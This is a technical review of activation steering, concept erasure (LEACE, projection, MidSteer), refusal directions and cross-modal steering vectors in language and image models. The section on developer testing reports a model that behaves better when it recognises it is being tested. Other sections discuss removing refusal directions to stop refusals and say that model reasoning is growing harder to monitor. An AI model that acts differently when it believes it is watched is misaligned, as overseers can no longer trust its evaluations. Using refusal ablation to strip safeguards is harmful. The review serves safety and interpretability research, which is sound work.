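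The explanation with the numbers 5 and −1 seems to be partly right. Grant and colleagues found that training pushed the activations towards the trait without the vector and away from it with the vector. But when they deleted the push along the trait direction and used no steering, the model still became almost as "evil" as before, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Removing that push is therefore not enough to prevent the trait. Deleting the push while steering was on weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so something else must also contribute.

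### Steering in training compared with steering afterwards

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared the two on a more ordinary task. They taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training had ended. A model that learns to state unfamiliar facts may also become readier to invent them, and hallucination did increase. They then adjusted each kind of steering until hallucination was back at its original level:

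| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning, no steering | 93% |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Steering afterwards | 37% |

Steering during training also left the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, intact, while steering afterwards lowered it substantially. The comparison is fair in that both methods had to reach the same level of hallucination, but it covers only one model and one task, and Chen and Arditi had helped to develop the method. They also found that preventative steering on harmless data had almost no effect on MMLU.

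In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and added three tests of how the models handle harmful requests. MMLU, which doesn't measure safety, varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength, but refusal changed a great deal. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering against hallucination during fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench from 72.3 to 4.4 percent. Hallucination itself stayed at 70 percent or more in all three models.

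That welcome side effect partly made up for damage that the fine-tuning had done. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data had attack success rates of 61 to 91 percent, compared with 8 to 48 percent for those trained on sycophantic data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, but the model complied with slightly fewer unsafe requests in another test. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise. Tang and colleagues also steered models at inference time and got every trait below 6 percent. But they used the original models, which had never learned the traits from bad data, so their figures can't show which method is better.

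A developer can get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Inoculation Prompting*. For example, a model trained on Spanish answers in capital letters under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole.

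It is unsettled whether steering or prompts work better. Samyani and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation*, found that steering matched or beat the prompts in all their settings. In several, the steered models were also less likely to show the trait again when someone put the old instruction back. A reader objected that some of the tests used only eight questions and that the rate of misaligned answers was as low as 1.4 percent without any protection, which leaves little room to show a difference. In Grant and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, prompts lowered the "evil" score to 0.9, while steering lowered it only to 55.8.

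### What language-model developers report

The companies that train the largest models have described a different use for steering: testing a model before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic dealt with this when assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found directions related to being tested, some with sparse autoencoders, and steered against them. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes gave more misaligned answers. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test, although steering can also disturb behaviour in unrelated ways.

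Anthropic also reads activations without changing them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, lists sparse autoencoder features among the practical tools Anthropic tried for investigating behaviour. In the same audit, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences to find cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so.

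By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, such readings had become routine. An automated investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how much the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its behavior. In *Anthropic Should Measure the Effect of Evaluation Awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Steering against the awareness, as in the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, would be one way to find out.

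In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning towards directly useful work. A year later, Lindsey (2026) explained a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability Team Priorities Update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

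## Is a concept a direction that can be subtracted?

Subtracting a concept from a list of numbers works cleanly only if its contribution is separate from everything else in the list. In language models, a concept is usually assumed to have one fixed direction for all inputs, so a question about yoga gets the same shift as a question about tax. Guidance in image generators doesn't need a fixed direction, because the network recomputes the concept's noise prediction from the unfinished picture at every step. The push away from nudity can therefore differ between a beach scene and a portrait, or between two steps of the same picture.

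### What subtracting a noise prediction does

A noise prediction approximates a scaled gradient of log-probability, so for a noisy picture $x$ and a text $c$, $e(c) \approx -\sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(c)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the picture, so its gradient is zero. Subtracting the prediction made without a text removes the middle term too:

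$$e(\text{concept}) - e(\text{none}) \approx -\sigma\,\nabla_x \log p(\text{concept} \mid x)$$

Now suppose an operator guides the picture towards a prompt with scale $s$ and away from a concept with strength $k$. Adding up the gradients gives

$$e \approx -\sigma\,\nabla_x \log \frac{p(x)\;p(\text{prompt} \mid x)^s}{p(\text{concept} \mid x)^k}$$

Subtracting the concept's term therefore amounts to dividing each picture's probability by a power of the probability that the picture shows the concept. The power is 6.5 for an ordinary negative prompt at $s = 7.5$. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to train the same kind of penalty into the model's weights.

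If two pictures are otherwise equally likely, but one has a 90 percent probability of showing nudity and the other 10 percent, dividing by that probability makes the second picture 9 times as likely as the first. Dividing by the probability to the power of 6.5 makes it about 1.6 million times as likely. But the formula also favours a picture with a probability of 0.1 percent over one with 1 percent, by a factor of about 3 million, even though neither is likely to show nudity. This may partly explain why Schramowski and colleagues found that negative prompts always changed the picture so much.

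Real samplers only approximate this division, even with a perfect network. The sampler works from a noisy picture, for which $p(\text{concept} \mid x)$ is an average over all the finished pictures it could become. The correct calculation would divide for each finished picture first and then average the results. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become picture A, with a 90 percent probability of nudity, or picture B, with 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so dividing by it multiplies the noisy picture's probability by 2. The correct factor is the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, which is 5.6. For a slightly different noisy picture with an 80 percent chance of becoming A, the sampler's factor is 1.35 and the correct factor is 2.9. Moving from that picture to the first one raises the sampler's factor by 48 percent and the correct factor by 92 percent, so in this case the sampler's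 push away from nudity is too weak.

Errors in the noise predictions and a limited number of steps make the approximation even less accurate. Safe Latent Diffusion also applies caps and thresholds, so its result no longer corresponds to any simple division.

### When concepts separate in a picture

The derivation shows what guidance does to a concept's probability but not whether the rest of the picture stays the same. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, found a condition under which it can. They call two concepts causally separable if one could produce the part of the image that each concept affects without knowing the other, and then combine the parts. The probability of the picture is then a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into

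$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = g_A(x) + g_B(x) + g_0(x)$$

Changing concept A changes only $g_A$. At any noisy picture, the possible changes in $g_A$ span a subspace, which represents the concept there. A concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L - 1$ dimensions, so one direction is enough for a concept with two values, though that direction can differ between noisy pictures. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of pictures and, for a diffusion model, that the concepts are separable at every noise level.

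To change the sex of the person in a portrait, Wang and colleagues compute the difference between the noise predictions for "a man" and "a woman" at each step. With $P$ as the projection onto that difference, they use

$$e_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,e(\text{original}) + P\,e(\text{new})$$

Concept algebra replaces the concept's part of the prediction with the corresponding part for a new prompt, whereas a negative prompt subtracts everything its text evokes. When Wang and colleagues used "male" as a negative prompt for "a portrait of a king", the figure still looked male, and other things in the picture changed. Concept algebra succeeded with "female" as the new prompt. Ten people also judged pictures of 49 unlikely combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in the style of a Baroque painting. They preferred concept algebra 48 percent of the time, direct prompting 16 percent, and adding the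 style's noise prediction 16 percent. They thought all three were bad in the remaining 20 percent.

Two concepts can't be separated when the look of one depends on the other. Male deer usually have antlers and men don't, so the way a picture shows sex depends on the species. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and applying it to a portrait of a nurse, but it didn't make the nurse male. Violence looks very different from one scene to the next, so it is probably also hard to separate from the rest of the picture.

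### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The papers use the term in different senses, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses.

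The version that would best justify subtraction is additive. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

where each $c_i$ is the vector for one concept present in the activation $h$. If this were exactly true, an operator could delete one term and leave the others intact. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) uses a weaker version, in which a concept has a single direction and the activation's component along it rises steadily with the strength of the concept.

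An even weaker claim is that a linear classifier can tell activations with the concept from those without it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that this doesn't guarantee a consistent direction for changing the concept. Suppose a concept moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 3) in texts about sport and from (0, 4) to (1, 1) in texts about food. A cut-off at 0.5 on the first coordinate perfectly separates activations with the concept from those without it. The average difference is (1, 0), but subtracting it from the sport activation (1, 3) gives (0, 3), which is far from the (0, 0) found without the concept.

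The hypothesis is false as a claim about all concepts. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists features that models don't represent as single directions. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. On a perfect circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart, so no fixed vector can move every day to the next. Linear methods may still work on a concept that needs several dimensions. The circle lies in a plane, so an operator could erase the day by removing both dimensions of that plane.

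If the hypothesis covers only some concepts, it is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any concept that fails was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, layer, concept and data. The result can depend on which concept is tested. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but 99 percent when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

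Lee and colleagues also distinguish between whether a model represents a concept linearly and whether its later layers use that representation. A classifier can test only the first, but steering depends on both. The mathematical arguments for linear representations apply to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

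### Removing every linear trace

Even if a concept has a direction, projecting out that direction may not be the best way to remove the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues developed a better method in *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure". They proved that a linear predictor of a concept can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. The "if" part holds because, under a convex measure of error such as squared error, a linear predictor can't do better than it would if every activation were replaced by the average for its class. If the averages are equal, the predictor then has nothing to distinguish the classes by.

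Many changes would make the averages equal. The one with the smallest mean squared change, among all linear maps plus a constant, is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the whole dataset. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, making their coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. $P$ then picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction when the concept is either present or absent.

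If the activations have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, then $\mu$ and $W$ drop out, leaving plain projection, as in the result of Gaintseva and colleagues. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and real activations generally don't meet it.

Suppose activations average (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, both classes are equally common, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The steering vector is then (2, 0), and the overall average is (2, 1).

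| Operation | With the concept, (3, 1) | Without it, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the steering vector | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Project out its direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| LEACE | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, though neither class averages zero there. LEACE sets it to the overall average. Counting only the class averages, the mean squared change is 5 for projection and 1 for LEACE. Neither method reproduces the concept-free average of (1, 1). LEACE hides whether the concept was present, which is useful for keeping a classifier from relying on someone's gender, but an operator who wants the model to behave as if the concept were absent needs a different method. Subtracting the concept vector gives the right result for activations with the concept but moves activations without it too far. Setting the first coordinate to 1 would move both class averages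 to (1, 1) and also leave no linear trace of the concept, with a mean squared change of 2. Herbster and colleagues' target steering, which moves activations to a chosen value, is close to this.

Correlations between coordinates make the difference between projection and LEACE larger. Suppose the activations have zero mean, variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and the concept shifts only the first coordinate. Projection turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), whereas LEACE turns it into (1, 1), keeping the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts. The mean squared change is 1 with LEACE, compared with 2 with projection.

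Belrose and colleagues tested their method by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model was using the linear information about parts of speech. An older method that ignores correlations raised the error to 3.24. Much of that increase came from damage to other information, so anyone relying on the older method would have overestimated how much the model needs parts of speech.

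The proof doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, or every way of using a linear score. Suppose a coordinate has the values 0, 0 and 3 in three activations with the concept and 1, 1 and 1 in three without it. Both averages are 1, so LEACE changes nothing, but checking whether the value is 1 identifies the concept every time. Ranking the activations by value also gives some information, because if we pair each activation that has the concept with each one that doesn't, the one with the concept has the lower value in two thirds of the pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about rankings in general.

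A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could in principle recover such a trace. Other researchers had tried to erase concepts so that particular nonlinear methods couldn't detect them, but the erasure worked poorly against different nonlinear methods. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear method, without destroying other information, is computationally infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture shows how often real models recover an erased concept in this way.

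Erasing a concept across a whole dataset can also leave traces of it within parts of that dataset. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from an older language model's representations of short biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between how often it recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Some gap can remain because making the average representations of women and men equal across all the biographies doesn't guarantee that they are equal within one profession, such as nursing.

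### Replacing one concept with another

Operators often want a substitute for the unwanted concept, such as a peaceful scene in place of a violent one. Doubling the projection reflects an activation to the opposite side, which can turn a horse into a motorcycle. Unfortunately, it also turns motorcycles into horses. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that this reflection is the smallest suitable change under the same conditions as projection. They then derived a one-way version, MidSteer. It looks for the smallest change after which the activations are correlated with the *old* concept's label in the way that they used to be correlated with the *new* concept's label:

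$$\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Z_{\text{old}}) = \operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_{\text{new}})$$

In the image generator SDXL, all the methods tested turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the CLIP score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with plain reflection but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. In Llama 2, the strongest setting of plain reflection slightly raised toxicity, from 0.371 to 0.380, and cut the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. MidSteer lowered toxicity to 0.281 without affecting unrelated concepts. Both methods are linear, so some of the harm that people attribute to the linear hypothesis may come from using the wrong linear operation.

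### How many directions does refusal have?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one vector is enough to turn refusal on or off, but other vectors may do the same. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

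The resulting directions had milder side effects than the usual difference of averages, which therefore isn't even the best single direction. Removing the usual direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new one lowered it to 51.4.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for families of directions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1$ and $b_2$, they required every mixture with non-negative weights, such as $0.6\,b_1 + 0.8\,b_2$, to control refusal too. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although control became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in small models.

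Perpendicular directions can still interfere. Removing one early in the network weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the other as strong as before at every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal much more than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the usual direction.

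A search like this can find directions that a model never uses by itself. However, Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing only the prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, which suggests that the model does use that one. They acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, so the directions may not represent fully distinct mechanisms. The result matters more for removing a concept than for adding one, because one working direction is enough to make a model refuse, but an operator who wants to suppress a concept completely may have to find every direction.

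More recent evidence also counts against relying on the usual refusal direction. Steering vectors for unrelated traits can weaken refusal as a side effect, and an obvious remedy is to remove the refusal direction from the steering vector. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that this barely helped in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5 to 35.0 percent, and removing the usual direction lowered it only to 33.6 percent. Removing a direction they had trained for the purpose lowered it to 15.7 percent. The trained direction was also a single direction, so this result shows that the usual one is incomplete but leaves open whether a single direction can be enough.

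Other behaviours have no unique direction either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples agreed in direction. The three differences in the earlier sycophancy example agreed closely, with cosines of 0.89, 0.95 and 1 with their average. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. His evidence is a correlation across behaviours, but an operator can still measure this agreement as a quick check before steering.

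### How layers pass on a change

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) partly explains why adding one fixed vector works as often as it does, even though activations are so complicated. The paper studies the Jacobian of each layer, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Any smooth function looks linear close up, but its slope can vary from point to point. The slope of $x^2$, for example, is 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$. Steering depends on whether the Jacobian is similar at different inputs, so that adding the same vector has a similar effect on each.

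Skifstad and colleagues compared the Jacobians at 50 activations in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a similarity score that is 1 when the Jacobians' strongest directions match completely. For unrelated inputs, the score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle ones. For prompts about the same subject, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

They used this regularity to build a steering method that predicts how later layers will alter a change to the activations. At every layer, it measures how strongly the current activation expresses the concept and corrects any difference from a target. In Llama 3 8B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 5.14 to 0.12 percent, and the MMLU score stayed about the same. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 55 to 85 percent, but the MMLU score fell from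 82.8 to 75.4.

This supports using linear tools, but it isn't evidence that each concept has one direction. Jacobians describe how layers pass on a change, regardless of what the change means, and Skifstad and colleagues still had to get the concept's direction from a difference of averages. The similarity was also weakest in the middle layers, where steering vectors usually work best, so a fixed vector added there is likely to have somewhat different effects on different inputs, even if it points in the right direction.

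## Do images and text share the same concept directions?

Most of the evidence for fixed concept directions comes from language models. Guidance doesn't depend on such directions, so its success isn't evidence that image generators have them. Researchers have since steered image generators with fixed vectors, and some describe steering as working on both text and images.

The claim that concept steering works for both images and text can mean two things. It may mean that the same procedure works in both kinds of model. In that procedure, researchers record activations with and without a concept and use the difference to steer. Or it may mean that the same vector works in both, so that a direction computed from sentences also changes pictures. The procedure could work in both kinds of model even if a language model's direction for violence had nothing in common with an image generator's.

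### The same procedure in image generators

In older image generators, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) therefore steers the outputs of those layers. It runs the generator on pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". For each prompt, it records the cross-attention outputs at every layer and denoising step, and averages them over the patches of the picture. It then averages the difference between the two prompts over many pairs and scales the result to length 1, which gives a steering vector for each layer and step.

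While the generator runs, the method changes each patch according to how much of the concept it contains. If $c$ is the cross-attention output for a patch and $s$ is the steering vector, the new output is

$$c' = c - \max(\beta\, s^T c,\ 0)\, s$$

The product $s^T c$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a patch. With a vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy, it was high in the patches where Snoopy was forming and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. Gaintseva and colleagues usually set $\beta = 2$, which reverses the concept's component instead of deleting it. For example, if $s = (1, 0)$, a patch at (3, 4) moves to (−3, 4), while one at (−1, 4) doesn't move. Without the maximum in the formula, the second patch would move to (1, 4) and gain some of the unwanted concept.

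On the I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without steering and 7 with it. Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting left 212, and AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against attacks, left 23. GPT-4o's rate of recognising Van Gogh fell from 95 to 25 percent, while its rate for other artists fell from 95 to 86 percent.

Broad harm was harder to suppress. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for all seven I2P categories into one, which lowered the share of inappropriate pictures only from 48.9 to 25.6 percent. Sexual content fell from 60.2 to 20.7 percent, but hate fell only from 44.2 to 29.0 percent. These results fit the suspicion that a concept that looks different in every scene has no single direction, although averaging seven vectors also dilutes each one.

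CASteer needs cross-attention layers, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 don't have. In these newer generators, text and image tokens go through the same attention operation and can influence each other. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers FLUX by changing the text tokens after they leave a block of layers. Each block adds an update to its input, as in a language model, so it matters whether the steering direction is computed from the updates or from the outputs. Suppose one coordinate of a text token enters a block at 4 when the prompt contains the concept and at 1 when it doesn't, and the block adds 3 and 2 respectively. The outputs are 7 and 3. Subtracting the difference between the updates changes 7 to 6, so most of the concept remains. Subtracting the difference between the outputs changes it to 3, the value without the concept.

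With real prompts the correction is only approximate, because the vector is an average over many pairs. The advantage was also smaller in practice than in this example. On I2P, steering the attention outputs left 97 nudity detections, and steering the block outputs left 85, with somewhat better image quality.

The full method also weakens the steering when the prompt has little to do with the concept. In FLUX Schnell, it reduced detections of nudity from 612 to 105, while FID rose only from 31.63 to 31.91. The best method that changes the weights left 342 detections. Konovalova and colleagues had to run several of the weight-changing methods without recommended settings for FLUX, so those methods may not have performed at their best. Small details were harder to remove than nudity. At the strongest setting tested, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93 to 52 percent, and the share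 with hats fell from 90 to 48 percent.

Konovalova and colleagues also tested whether the direction has to change during image generation. They computed each block's vector at the first denoising step and reused it at all the others, which worked about as well as recomputing it at every step. Vectors from FLUX Schnell, which takes four steps, also worked in FLUX Dev, the slower model from which it was distilled. These vectors reduced detections in FLUX Dev from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for the model's own vectors. Gaintseva and colleagues had similar success transferring vectors from a fast version of SDXL to the original. At least in these models, a concept's direction can therefore be stable enough to use the same vector at every step.

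Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, found another resemblance to language models, in which steering usually works best in the middle layers. They added random noise to one block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at a time. Noise in an early block made the whole picture unrecognisable, noise in a middle block changed the subject, such as Taylor Swift's face, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. They then computed the difference between an unwanted concept and a safe one in a middle block, and added this single vector to the early and middle blocks at every step. This cut the detection rate for nudity from 73.9 to 22.0 percent, while a negative prompt cut it to 29.6 percent. In FLUX, steering cut the rate from 35.9 to 2.3 percent, and a negative prompt did not help.

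Both of these methods for newer image generators act on the text tokens inside the model. They show that a direction applied to those tokens can control the image, but each generator still needs vectors computed from its own activations.

### One formula for text and pictures

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, used the same method in language models and image generators. Their method, Activation Transport, addresses a weakness of fixed vectors. Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, but activations with a concept may be more spread out than those without it. Activation Transport instead fits a straight line for each coordinate:

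$$T(a) = \omega a + b$$

Rodríguez and colleagues find the line by sorting the coordinate's values in both sets of examples, pairing them in order, and minimising the squared error. If the values are 2, 4 and 6 in toxic texts and 1, 2 and 3 in harmless ones, the best line is $T(a) = 0.5a$, which maps the toxic values exactly onto the harmless ones. Subtracting a fixed vector would instead lower each toxic value by 2, the difference between the averages. This would give 0, 2 and 4, and both 0 and 4 are outside the harmless range.

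If $\omega = 1$, the line only shifts the values, which is what an ordinary steering vector does. Activation addition, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention are all of this kind, and differ in how they compute the shift. Activation Transport also has a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$a' = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the toxic value 6 moves to 4.5, halfway to its target of 3. When removing a concept, the method does not change values outside the range of the examples, because the fitted line is least reliable there. It also fits the layers in order, with the earlier layers already steered, so that each fit includes the effects of the earlier changes.

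Activation Transport reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.56 percent in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80 to 1.35 percent in Llama 3 8B. MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. A version that only shifted the averages did about as well, with 0.54 and 1.38 percent, so also correcting for spread hardly mattered here. The more useful result is that applying the mapping at full strength, $\lambda = 1$, worked best for reducing toxicity, increasing truthfulness and changing the style of pictures, whereas the best strength for inference-time intervention varied from 1 to 8 between models and tasks.

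Rodríguez and colleagues tested two image generators, SDXL and FLUX Schnell. To add a style such as watercolour, they fitted the lines on prompts with and without the style. In SDXL, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the style rose from about 12 to 95 percent, and the pictures kept about 80 percent of their similarity to the original prompt. They also tried to remove objects that the prompt said were absent. When given a prompt about a plate of food with no pink elephant, SDXL drew the elephant, but it gradually disappeared as they increased $\lambda$.

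Refusal steering has also been tested in language models that generate text through denoising, much as image generators produce images. A masked diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over several denoising steps. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure for finding a refusal direction in such models, and again a single direction had a large effect on refusal. They also found useful directions at tokens *before* the user's request. In an ordinary language model, those tokens contain no information about the request, but in a masked diffusion model every position can draw on the whole text. Steering had the most influence in the early denoising steps.

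In a model trained on English and Chinese, a refusal direction from one language also worked in the other. That direction didn't work reliably in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. This is unsurprising because training two networks separately doesn't make them use the same coordinate for the same concept. The direction (1, 0) might represent refusal in one and something unrelated in the other. A network that generates both text and pictures is therefore the best place to test whether one vector can steer both.

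### The same vector for text and pictures

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, ran this test on three such models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each model represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and uses the same weights to predict the next token in both text and pictures. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder that had learned to relate pictures to language, while the other two models use encoders trained only to reconstruct pixels.

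The researchers chose eight concepts, each with two opposite ends, such as happy and sad. For each concept, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and recorded the activation at the last word. They also made 100 pairs of pictures by having an image editor change a scene towards each end, and averaged the activations over all image tokens. The average difference within pairs, scaled to length 1, gave a text vector and an image vector for every layer. They added each vector to text tokens and to image tokens, in early, middle or late groups of layers, while the model responded to 20 neutral prompts per concept.

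Gemini 3.7 Flash judged the results. It saw the steered and unsteered outputs in random order and had to decide which showed more of, say, happiness. A wrong answer or a tie counted as a failure. On 320 other pairs, its agreement with people was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeng and colleagues averaged the success rate over all steering strengths to get a score $A$ for each vector, then defined recovery as the transferred vector's score divided by the native one's:

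$$\text{recovery on images} = \frac{A(\text{text vector on images})}{A(\text{image vector on images})}$$

Recovery on images is the text vector's score on images divided by the image vector's score on images. If the text vector scored 0.60 and the image vector scored 0.80, recovery would be 75 percent. Recovery on text is the image vector's score on text divided by the text vector's score on text.

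In UniAR's middle layers, recovery averaged 84 percent on images and 74 percent on text. The two averages don't cover quite the same concepts. The figure for images includes left-right position, which had a recovery of only 7 percent; without it, the average would be about 95 percent. The figure for text leaves that concept out, because even the text vector barely worked on it. The next table averages recovery over all three models and all three groups of layers:

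| Concept | Text vectors on images | Image vectors on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 95% | 95% |
| Young or old | 145% | 60% |
| Clean or dirty | 97% | 69% |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 106% | 70% |
| Small or large | 112% | 32% |
| Near or far | 93% | 82% |
| Left or right | 8% | 1% |
| Blue or red | 97% | 88% |

Size transferred well from text to images but poorly in the other direction, even in UniAR. Left-right position mostly failed to transfer, and the native vectors usually couldn't control it either.

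A weak native vector can push recovery above 100 percent even without an unusually successful transfer. In the middle layers, image vectors scored an average of 0.83 on images in UniAR, compared with 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. A text vector that scored 0.53 in Emu3.5 would have a recovery of 120 percent but would be much less effective than UniAR's image vectors. Recovery also doesn't account for the steering strength needed. The researchers chose a separate range of strengths for each setting, extending just past the point where outputs broke down. For steering images in Emu3.5 and Liquid, the range was about three times as wide for text vectors as for image vectors.

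Text vectors may still be the better choice in these models, because it is much easier to make pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect than pairs of pictures that do. For example, editing a picture to make a chair larger may also change the room around it.

### Why a vector can transfer

Zeng and colleagues considered two explanations. A model might place happy sentences and happy pictures close together, so their differences from sad ones would be similar. Or it might keep text and pictures apart but arrange each group in a similar way. For example, sad and happy sentences could average (0, 0) and (1, 0), while sad and happy pictures average (0, 50) and (1, 50). The happy sentences are far from the happy pictures, but the step from sad to happy is (1, 0) in both groups.

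UniAR resembles the second case. In its middle layers, the average happy picture was 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture. Even so, the text and image vectors had a cosine of 0.47 for happiness and 0.60 for colour, whereas random vectors would have a cosine very close to 0.

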